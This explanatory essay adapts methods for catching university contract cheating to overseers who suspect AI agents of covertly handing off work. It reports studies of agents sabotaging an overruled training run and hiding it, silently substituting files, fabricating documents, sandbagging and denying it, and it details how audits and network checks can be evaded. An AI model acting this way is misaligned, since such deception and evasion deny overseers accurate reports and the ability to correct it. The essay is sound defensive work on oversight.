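Part of the problem may be that the quiz was too short. The scores took only four values (50%, 66.7%, 83.3% and 100%), as they would with six questions, so a student could make at most one mistake and pass. An author with an 85% chance of answering each question correctly would fail about 22% of the time.

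Students who remembered more details from an unrelated passage about a bank robbery also tended to score higher. Scores had no clear relationship with the markers' ratings of 28 warning signs of contract cheating. About 62% of the students said the software made them nervous, and some complained that it had quizzed them on quotations rather than their own words. People remember the meaning of what they wrote for longer than the exact wording, so Quesnel and Stoesz suggest asking about meaning instead.

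Buyers can also prepare. In later laboratory experiments by the same team, people submitted either their own writing or someone else's. Preliminary results indicate that those who studied the outsourced or AI-generated text beforehand scored well enough to pass as its authors.

A human interviewer can follow up on an odd answer, which a quiz can't do. TEQSA advises trained investigators to ask for information before they make accusations. Its interview template begins with open questions, such as how the student researched the assignment, who they discussed it with and which computer they used. The interviewer waits until later to bring up a stranger's name in the file's properties or an editing time that doesn't fit the student's account. A student who saw this evidence first could make up a story to fit it.

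TEQSA also recommends the University of New South Wales's "Courageous Conversations", an informal stage in which students who admit misconduct avoid the most serious penalties. TEQSA calls the approach highly effective but gives no figures.

There appear to be no good estimates of how often vivas catch students who bought their essays, or how often they implicate students who wrote their own. A proper trial would have examiners question both real authors and people who have had time to study a bought essay, without knowing who is who.

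### Why an agent's explanations are weak evidence

Vivas work badly on agents because an agent can study a subcontractor's text with no effort. If the text is in its context, the agent can quote any sentence, define any term and give a plausible reason for every choice. The agent is like the students who studied their outsourced essays, but it remembers the text much better.

An honest agent may know less about its own work than a student would. It remembers only what is in its context or its files, and compaction may have removed the part where it made a decision. If the overseer asks for the reason, the agent will probably give one anyway. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers picked a model's choice at random and then added it to the model's history. The model's later explanation supported whichever choice had been picked.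 When the history already contained both a choice and a reason for it, the model gave that reason. The overseer can trust the explanation in that case, but could also have read it in the record.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested what happens when a questioner misstates a model's choice. Wu had fifteen models each choose between two answers, then told them they had picked the other one and asked them to explain why. Nine of the models almost always objected when their original reasoning was still in view. When the reasoning was removed and only a label recorded the original choice, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still objected nearly every time. Models gave way far more often under explicit pressure to change their minds, at a median rate of 91.4%.

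People, too, are easily misled about their own decisions. Wu had 50 participants choose between two answers and then, on some trials, presented the other answer as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Asking about a decision the author never made therefore can't reliably expose someone who handed off the work, because honest people and honest agents also fall for it.

Questions about facts are more useful than questions about reasons because the overseer can check the answers. A fluent explanation that can't be checked is almost no evidence that the agent did the work. If an agent says it tried two other methods first, the file history should contain some trace of them. If there is no trace, the agent's account is wrong, though the agent may only have lost the relevant context.

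### Whether agents recognise their own work

Showing the agent a passage and asking whether it wrote it would probably reveal little. If the whole trajectory is in the agent's context, the agent can look up the answer, but so can the overseer. Otherwise the agent has to recognise its own writing, and models are poor at this.

*Know Thyself?* also gave its ten models a yes-or-no version of the authorship test. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so one that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged only 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words. GLM-4.5 claimed to have written nearly half of the texts, while GPT-5 claimed almost none. In one case GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

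In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and found that how well they recognize their own text depends heavily on how the question is put. Models did best when picking their own text from a pair. They were close to chance when judging a single text that appeared in the conversation as their own earlier reply, which is roughly the situation of an agent questioned about its work.

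Models also tended to claim whichever text they thought was better. As a result, they recognised their own work almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. This is a problem for overseers because a stuck agent has the most to gain from a stronger subcontractor, and it might then claim the subcontractor's work without intending to deceive.

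*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice text someone has inserted into their replies. The inserted text argued against the model's usual preference on a harmless subject, such as independent versus blockbuster games. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned an untouched reply. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But warning models about insertions in advance also made them disown more of their own text.

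The results were less consistent on records of programming tasks. Some models claimed successful runs more readily than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. It also disowned 88% of inserted records that showed serious misconduct, but the researchers had no genuine records of this kind for comparison, and a model might disown such conduct even if it were its own.

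Models rarely pointed out someone else's text without being asked about it. When the researchers simply asked them to continue a conversation that contained such text, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on it. An agent's silence about foreign text therefore doesn't show that its work contains none.

A model's internal states carry some trace of whether it wrote a text, even if the model can't reliably report it. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models are less uncertain about the next token when they process their own text than when they process another model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism, in which a model checks its output against its earlier intentions. An overseer with access to the agent's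 weights could measure the uncertainty directly instead of asking the agent, but this wouldn't reveal a hand-off to another copy of the same model.

### Direct questions about conduct

An agent that can't recognise its own prose may still be able to report what it did, if its context includes that part of the job. The overseer can ask it to attest to the work, which means stating that specific claims about the work are true.

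*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated case studies published by Anthropic, describes one case in which this worked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. It had objected to the plan, and the project lead had overruled it. Before the training run, the agent replaced the file that specified what to remove with one containing only zeros. The run finished normally but removed nothing. The agent reported the run as successful and didn't mention the swap.

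The project lead then asked whether the run had used the approved file, whether the summary had left out any local changes, and whether the release owner should treat this as the reviewed run. The agent admitted the swap and later said the questions had "left me no room to lie by omission".

When the project lead asked only for a summary, the agent could mislead the team by leaving something out. When asked specific questions, it had to either admit what it had done or lie outright. Such questions take so little effort that an overseer could ask them after every job.

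This was a single transcript, so it doesn't show how often attestation works. In 20 runs of the scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project 19 times and hid it 11 times. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, partly by trying them on Gemini. In 12 of its runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The agent also did the sabotage itself, without a subcontractor, though it did pass off one thing as another, as an agent does in a covert hand-off.

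Agents also hide ordinary failures, even without any disagreement over the task. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, call this "upward deception", after employees who conceal bad news from their superiors. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that couldn't be completed as instructed, for example because a tool was broken or a document was missing. In one group of tasks, the agent couldn't open the file it needed, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. On average, agents used the substitute without saying so 54% of the time. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they fabricated one 45% of the time without indicating that it was fake.

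The silent use of a substitute file is the closest of these to a covert hand-off. The agent fails at the assigned method, uses a substitute, and presents the result without mentioning the change. In PostTrainBench, Kimi K2.5 also turned to a substitute after repeated failures, but it left a note.

Guo and colleagues reduced the deception by telling agents not to guess and to report any problems. The rate fell from 64% to 25% for a DeepSeek model, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Removing the requirement to answer in a fixed format also cut the rate by between 23 and 40 percentage points. An attestation form should therefore leave room for "I don't know" and for an explanation. The researchers didn't question the agents afterwards, so it's unknown how many would have admitted the truth if asked.

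Newer models still deceive in such situations. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was neutral, while the other added pressure, a reward, weak checks or a conflict between goals. In long tasks, these additions raised the average rate of deception from 31% to 87%. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% to nearly 100%. In tool-use tasks, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, so an overseer should avoid promising the agent anything for a clean answer. Treating admissions leniently may help with students, but there is no comparable evidence that it makes agents more honest.

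### What a denial and a confession are worth

An agent's denial is very weak evidence that it did the work itself. An honest agent that did the work will deny a hand-off, but so will a dishonest one that passed it on, and so may an agent that no longer has the relevant part of the job in its context.

Lie detectors can't yet reliably tell whether an agent's denial is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. Three detectors that used the models' internal activations or the probabilities of their answers had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to select models that knew they were lying. If an overseer can read the agent's reasoning from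 the time of the suspected hand-off, that reasoning is likely to be more useful than the denial.

A confession is stronger evidence, but it can be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that had no hidden goal but still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession, with details that came largely from the question.

The overseer should ask neutral questions that don't name the suspected subcontractor, because a confession that only repeats what the question suggested adds little. If the agent names a model and a time, the overseer can check the provider's bill for a call to that model at that time. Such a call is strong evidence by itself, and the confession helps by showing the overseer where to look.

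### Questions to check against the records

The overseer can save the agent's context before compaction, load it into several fresh copies of the same model version, and ask each copy the same question in different words. This way, one answer can't influence another, and the agent that is still working doesn't learn about the questioning. Disagreement between the copies suggests that the agent is guessing, but agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true, because the copies may all invent the same thing.

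| Question | Record to compare | Answer that needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| How did this section change between your first draft and the final version? | File history | The agent describes drafts that never existed |
| Which approaches did you try and abandon? | Commands and failed test runs | It names an attempt that left no trace |
| Which sources did you open to support this claim? | Tool results | It cites a document that it never received |
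| What task material did you send elsewhere, and where? | Network logs and provider bills | It leaves out a recorded upload |
| Did anyone or anything outside the approved list produce any part of this file? | Passage search and subagent logs | It says no, but a finished draft arrived from outside |
| Does your summary leave out anything that would change how I use this work? | The whole record | It says no, but the record contains an unreported substitution |

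The open questions come first and the requests for attestation last, as in TEQSA's template. The overseer shouldn't reveal the logs until the agent has answered. An honest agent may have little to say about drafts or abandoned approaches because it wrote the section in one pass. A short answer is therefore not suspicious, but one that contradicts the records needs an explanation.

### Repeating the work in isolation

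Having the agent do comparable work alone usually gives better evidence than questioning it. Quesnel and Stoesz cite an Australian study that compared students' marks on supervised and unsupervised assessments to look for signs of outsourcing. An agent's overseer can make a much more careful comparison, because they can run the same model on as many tasks as their budget allows.

The isolated runs should have the same model version, software, instructions, tools, time and budget as the submitted work. Ideally, the only difference is that the agent cannot get unapproved help. If the tasks require web research, the overseer can supply saved copies of relevant pages.

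Suppose an agent succeeded on 8 of 10 submitted tasks but on only 4 of 20 comparable tasks in isolation. If its true success rate were exactly 20%, the probability of at least 8 successes in 10 would be the sum of the probabilities of 8, 9 and 10:

45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

That is about 1 in 13,000, but it overstates the evidence, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate. With 4 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. At 40%, the probability of at least 8 successes in 10 would be about 0.012.

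Fisher's exact test allows for this uncertainty. Of the 30 attempts, 12 succeeded. If isolation made no difference, any 10 of the 30 attempts would be equally likely to be the submitted ones. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose 10 attempts from 30, and 79,761 of them include at least 8 of the 12 successes. The probability is therefore 79,761 / 30,045,015, or about 1 in 380. This is 34 times the first figure but still low enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

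Smaller samples give much weaker evidence. With the same success rates but half as many tasks (4 of 5 submitted and 2 of 10 isolated), the probability rises to 0.047. The method also misses occasional hand-offs. If the agent had got help with only a couple of tasks and succeeded on 4 of 10 submitted tasks and 4 of 20 isolated ones, the probability would be 0.23, which is no real evidence of a difference.

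A single suspicious report is even harder to judge. If the agent succeeded once and then failed 20 times in isolation, the probability that its only success would come first by chance is 1 in 21. Even that figure overstates the evidence of a handoff if the overseer picked out the report because it was unusually good.

Fisher's test also assumes the attempts are independent. Two runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 different tasks are better than 10 tasks run twice. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, the overseer can prepare all 30 tasks before the job and choose at random which 10 to assign in the ordinary way.

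### Innocent causes of a gap

Even a large gap shows only that something differed between the two settings. There are several possible causes besides a hidden subcontractor:

- The submitted tasks were easier, or someone scored them more leniently.
- Isolation removed a permitted tool, source or subagent. Smyth and colleagues' agents, for example, reported fewer defects without subagents.
- The provider updated the model between the two sets of tasks, or a slower machine left the agent less time to work.
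- The agent had useful notes from earlier jobs that it couldn't open in isolation.
- It made several attempts at each submitted task and handed in the best one.

The last of these could explain the whole gap in the example. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts, and can tell when it has succeeded, has a 79% chance of at least one success in seven attempts. An honest agent would produce roughly the same figures if the overseer gave it time for only one attempt in isolation. The overseer can test such explanations by changing one condition at a time, such as allowing more attempts or restoring the notes, and checking whether the gap closes.

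An agent may also fail the isolated tasks on purpose. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages, and to deny underperforming when asked. An agent that underperformed only in isolation would wrongly appear to have needed help with its submitted work. The overseer can make the isolated tasks look like ordinary jobs, vary their language and wording, and search the trajectories for correct results that the agent later discarded. These measures may still fail to expose an agent that recognises the test.

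An agent that does hand off its work has the opposite incentive, to perform as well as it can when it redoes the work alone. It could also narrow the gap between the redone work and the original by asking its subcontractor for mediocre work.

Success in isolation is easier to interpret than failure, because an agent can deliberately perform below its ability but not above it. If it does as well alone as it did on the submitted tasks, the overseer has good reason to trust the measurement of its ability. But it may still have handed off the submitted tasks, perhaps to another copy of its own model, and sent confidential material along with them.

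## Weighing the evidence and deciding

After running these checks, an overseer may have a flag from a style check, an odd connection in a log and an agent that denies handing off the work. How strongly a flag suggests a hand-off depends on how often agents hand off work. When hand-offs are rare, most flags are false alarms, even if the test is good.

Suppose agents covertly hand off 1% of their tasks. The overseer's style test catches 90% of hand-offs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 7% of honest tasks (its false-positive rate). These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for covert hand-offs. Of 10,000 tasks, about 100 are hand-offs, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 693 of the 9,900 honest tasks. Only 90 of the 783 flags are correct, so a flagged task has an 11.5% chance of being a hand-off.

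Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a similar example of a test that correctly classifies 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human-written ones. A flagged essay has a 16% chance of being AI-written if 1% of essays are, and a 95% chance if half are.

The right starting figure for agents is uncertain and could be far below 1%. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 trajectories. The alerts covered misbehaviour in general, and the monitor may have missed some, so this isn't a hand-off rate. But if hand-offs were that rare, a task flagged by the style test would have about a 1 in 780 chance of having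 been handed off.

The starting figure should be much higher for an agent that has been failing at its task for hours and has an open internet connection. If 20% of such agents hand off the work, the same flag means a 76% chance that this one did. The overseer should use the rate for comparable jobs, not the agent's average across all its work.

### Adding a second test

Suppose the overseer also checks the network logs of every flagged task, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. This second check flags 72 of the 90 real hand-offs and about 14 of the 693 honest tasks. A task that both checks flag therefore has about an 84% chance (72 in 86) of being a hand-off.

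A quicker way to get this figure is to multiply odds. The odds of a hand-off start at 1 to 99. Each positive result multiplies them by the test's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is 12.9 for the style test and 40 for the network check:

(1/99) × 12.9 × 40 ≈ 5.2

Odds of 5.2 to 1 are the same as a probability of 84%.

Requiring both tests to agree also misses more hand-offs, since the pair catches 72 of every 100 while the style test alone catches 90. The loss can be much larger, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) shows for AI-generated images. In that study, requiring two detectors to agree cut the false-positive rate from 28% to 2%. Requiring the two least similar detectors to agree eliminated false positives but caught only 7.5% of the AI images.

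### Two tests of the same text

The 84% figure relies on the tests being independent, meaning that an honest report that fails the style test is no more likely than other honest reports to fail the network check. This assumption is reasonable because unusual wording doesn't cause network connections.

Assuming that the two tests err independently would be a mistake if the overseer replaced the network check with a punctuation test, even one that also flagged 80% of hand-offs and 2% of honest reports. Whatever made an honest report's wording unusual, such as a new style guide, may have changed its punctuation too. Suppose the punctuation test flags 20% of the honest reports that the style test has already flagged, instead of 2%. Both tests then flag 139 honest reports and 72 real hand-offs, and the probability that a report flagged by both is a hand-off falls from 84% to 34%. In the most extreme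 case, the punctuation test flags only reports that the style test has already flagged, and the probability is 29%, the same as with the punctuation test alone.

Real detectors can overlap this much. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written without AI. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. All seven wrongly flagged 18 of the essays, when about three at most would be expected if their errors were independent.

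Different tests of the same text don't always raise the same false alarms, though. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two differently built detectors on 1.77 million web pages, on which any flag would be a mistake. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. However, they tended to miss the same AI-written pages. The researchers left out a newer version of one detector because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

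An overseer can measure the overlap by running both tests on honest reference samples. If the tests were independent, with false-positive rates of 7% and 2%, about 0.14% of honest reports would be flagged by both, or fewer than one in 300. If both tests flag the same three or more reports out of 300 honest ones, the overseer should treat them as little better than one test.

### How universities decide

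Universities use the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, so they decide whether misconduct is more likely than not. On the invented figures, the style flag, at 11.5%, falls well short of this standard. The style flag and network check together meet it, but the style and punctuation tests don't. TEQSA also asks for "clear and convincing evidence", which American courts treat as a higher standard, so a university would be unwise to rely on 51%.

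The university has to prove its case against a student, according to the *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales. Decision-makers should consider a range of evidence, understand the limits of detection software and give reasons for their findings. The student should receive all the relevant evidence in time to answer it.

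TEQSA advises investigators to supplement file and platform records with a marker's formal opinion and an analysis of the work's references. They should also check records from the rest of the student's degree, because students who get away with contract cheating may do it again. Investigators also have to report results that don't fit the accusation. In Crockett's experience, different style analyses of one student's work very rarely all agree, so someone who reports only the analysis that supports the accusation is overstating the case.

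The TEQSA guide places investigations within a layered model called the Educational Integrity Enforcement Pyramid. Under this model, a university needs systems at several levels, combining detection tools, trained staff and institutional policies, because no single measure is enough. According to the guide, a university that under-reports cheating is probably missing at least one level. Likewise, an overseer of AI agents who has no recorded hand-offs should ask whether anyone has been looking for them.

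### Wrongful accusations

Universities have learned much of this from wrongly accusing students of using AI. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents at Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated", but said it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she lost out on one of them.

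Error rates vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on the same academic texts, all written before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. Error rates also depend on a detector's settings. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), one detector's very low false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use.

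A detector with a low false-positive rate can still flag people who use permitted help. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran two commercial detectors on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. But when a model rewrote an author's abstract to improve the prose, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers put AI-written versions through software designed to evade detection, the detectors flagged 4% or fewer. An author who openly used AI to polish a draft was therefore more likely to be flagged than one who used such software to hide AI writing. An overseer could likewise wrongly flag an agent whose approved helper edited its report.

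Even the best possible detector would produce some false accusations, because a university rarely knows how a particular student writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university where 10% of students write so much like an AI model that any test must flag their essays at a rate no more than five percentage points below its rate for the model's. A test that catches 80% of AI-written essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays. The figures are illustrative, but the trade-off applies to any test that uses only one finished text.

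Poor procedure makes these errors worse. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York court annulled a finding against a student whose essay had received an AI score of 100% from Turnitin. The university had not considered the student's results from two other detectors, which reportedly gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The official who issued the finding had also handled the appeal. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes another case, in which a university treated false references as a strong sign of AI use but didn't explain why the student's drafts and list of correct sources had failed to persuade it. The university agreed to reconsider.

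Panels can also misinterpret an honest answer. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes a student who told a viva panel about using Google to find synonyms. The panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase.

The accusation itself does harm. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of 22 students who had been investigated, and more than half reported extremely severe anxiety. The sample is small, and some of the students may have cheated.

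### What changes when the suspect is an agent

Rerunning an agent's work harms no student, so the overseer can act on much weaker evidence. Suppose a rerun costs $20, and relying on a covertly outsourced report would cost $500 on average. If the rerun prevents that loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a hand-off is above 4%. A single style flag is enough, since it puts the chance at 11.5%. However, a rerun can't recover data the agent has already sent out.

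An overseer who planned ahead also has the agent's whole trajectory, a far better record than the drafts and notes a university may have to request from a student. Garland's trade-off is less severe if the overseer has reference samples of the agent's writing, unless the subcontractor is another copy of the same model.

A fault in one agent is rarely unique to it, because thousands of copies may share the same model and instructions. Restricting only the flagged copy would therefore do little. False alarms come in batches for the same reason. If a model update changes every copy's style overnight, 500 flags the next morning may have a single harmless cause, and the overseer shouldn't count them as 500 separate pieces of evidence.

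People still bear the consequences when the overseer accuses a vendor or the agent's operator. A small company accused of secretly serving a cheaper model may lose its customers, and the employee who configured an agent may lose their job. Both should get the protections that the Adelphi student lacked, including having their own evidence considered and being able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

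### A decision procedure

The cheap steps come first, and the overseer can stop as soon as the records settle the matter.

1. Preserve the records, including network logs and bills, before questioning the agent. If confidential data may still be leaving, block the connection immediately.
2. Check whether anyone authorised the delegation. Use the rule and helper list as they stood when the job began, and check that the rule was still in the agent's context.
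3. Trace the output passage by passage. Write down the innocent explanations that would produce the same evidence, and look for records that would confirm or exclude them.
4. Seek an independent second source. If the suspicion began with the text, look for something that doesn't depend on the text, preferably a record held by another company.
5. Repeat the work in isolation. This often provides a usable replacement even if it doesn't settle who did the original.
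6. Accept the work, redo it, restrict the agent or report the case. More than one of the last three may apply.

| Outcome | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Accept | The records account for every substantive passage and show that any help was permitted |
| Redo | A substantive passage has no known origin, or the expected loss from a hand-off is greater than the cost of a rerun |
| Restrict | A forbidden hand-off is more likely than not, on at least two independent kinds of evidence |
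| Report | A record that the agent could not alter supports the finding, the innocent explanations have failed, and any person or company accused has had a chance to reply |

A report should answer three questions separately: who did the work, whether the rule forbade handing it off, and whether the agent disclosed the handoff. Good evidence on one question is not evidence on the others, and none of the answers establishes that the agent intended to deceive.

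### An invented case

A consultancy has an agent write an 8,000-word market report for a client. The rule allows one subagent, for searching only, and forbids any other model. On its disclosure form, the agent lists the subagent's searches and no other help. The style test flags the report. Past audits suggest that about 1% of such jobs involve a hand-off, and starting from that rate, the flag raises the chance that this one did to 11.5%. The overseer copies the records and confirms that the rule stayed in the agent's context throughout the job.

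The overseer then learns that the consultancy gave its agents a new style guide a week earlier, after all the reference samples were written, which seems to explain the flag completely. To test this, the overseer has the agent write 40 reports in isolation under the new guide. The style test flags 22 of them, a false-positive rate of 55%. At that rate, the original flag raises the chance of a hand-off only from 1% to 1.6%, and the overseer nearly closes the case.

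But the style guide explains only the flag. It isn't evidence that the agent wrote the report, and the procedure requires a trace before acceptance. The trace, which takes a few minutes, shows that the subagent sent the main agent a finished 1,400-word section on pricing, although it had permission only to search.

According to its log, the subagent sent the instructions for the section, along with the client's price list, to a search service. The network check raised no alarm because the service's address was on the approved list, but the company behind the service also offers a chat model at that address. At the overseer's request, the company supplies its usage records, which list one call to the chat model during the job. The reply was 1,900 tokens long, and a 1,400-word text is roughly 1,870 tokens. These records are an independent second source of evidence because the agent couldn't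 alter them and they don't depend on writing style.

When the overseer asks what the subagent contributed, the main agent answers that the subagent only searched. This is false, because the subagent had given it the finished section. But nothing in the main agent's context mentioned the chat model, so there is no evidence that it knew about the outside help. The main agent is then tested alone and writes an acceptable pricing section in seven of ten attempts. This doesn't show that it wrote the original section, only that it probably could have.

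The overseer replaces the section, blocks the chat model for all 300 agents with the same setup, and searches the service's records for similar calls. The consultancy tells the client that its price list went to an outside company, since the logs show this. The overseer sends the logs to the vendor that supplied the subagent and asks for an explanation before blaming it. The vendor finds that a recent update let the subagent use every function of an approved service. The final report therefore describes an unauthorised, undisclosed hand-off that a faulty update made possible, and doesn't accuse the vendor of deception.

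### Setting a random audit rate

This case began with a flag that turned out to be nearly worthless. The overseer has to check some tasks at random to find hand-offs that raise no flag.

Suppose the overseer audits a share *r* of tasks, using a check with sensitivity *s*. The chance of catching any particular hand-off is *rs*, because the overseer has to select the task and the check has to work. The chance of missing it is 1 − *rs*, and the chance of missing all of *n* hand-offs is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

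1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ

With a 10% audit rate, a sensitivity of 80% and 20 hand-offs, this is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. The overseer can also work backwards from the result they want. For a 95% chance of catching at least one hand-off with the same check, they need these audit rates:

| Hand-offs in the period | Share of tasks to audit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.7% |

Random audits are therefore good at exposing repeated hand-offs but poor at catching a single one. If an agent hands off work just once, even auditing every task gives only an 80% chance of finding it. When one leak would be a disaster, the overseer should restrict connections in advance instead of relying on audits.

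The base-rate problem applies to audits too. If 100 of 10,000 tasks involve hand-offs and an audit covers 370 tasks (3.7%), a check with a 2% false-positive rate would catch about three hand-offs and raise about seven false alarms. Each positive result therefore still has to go through the procedure.

The formula also assumes that the check succeeds or fails independently on each hand-off. But copies of one agent may all use the same route, and the check may be unable to detect that route. If there is a 20% chance of this, the chance of catching at least one hand-off can't exceed 80%, however many there are. Using two different kinds of check in the audits reduces this risk.

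The overseer should choose which tasks to audit after the agent submits them, so that the agent can't behave differently on those tasks. It makes sense to audit confidential jobs and jobs with repeated failures more heavily, but some audits should be drawn at random from all tasks to provide a base rate for judging later flags. Even if 300 random audits with a sensitivity of 80% find no hand-offs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.
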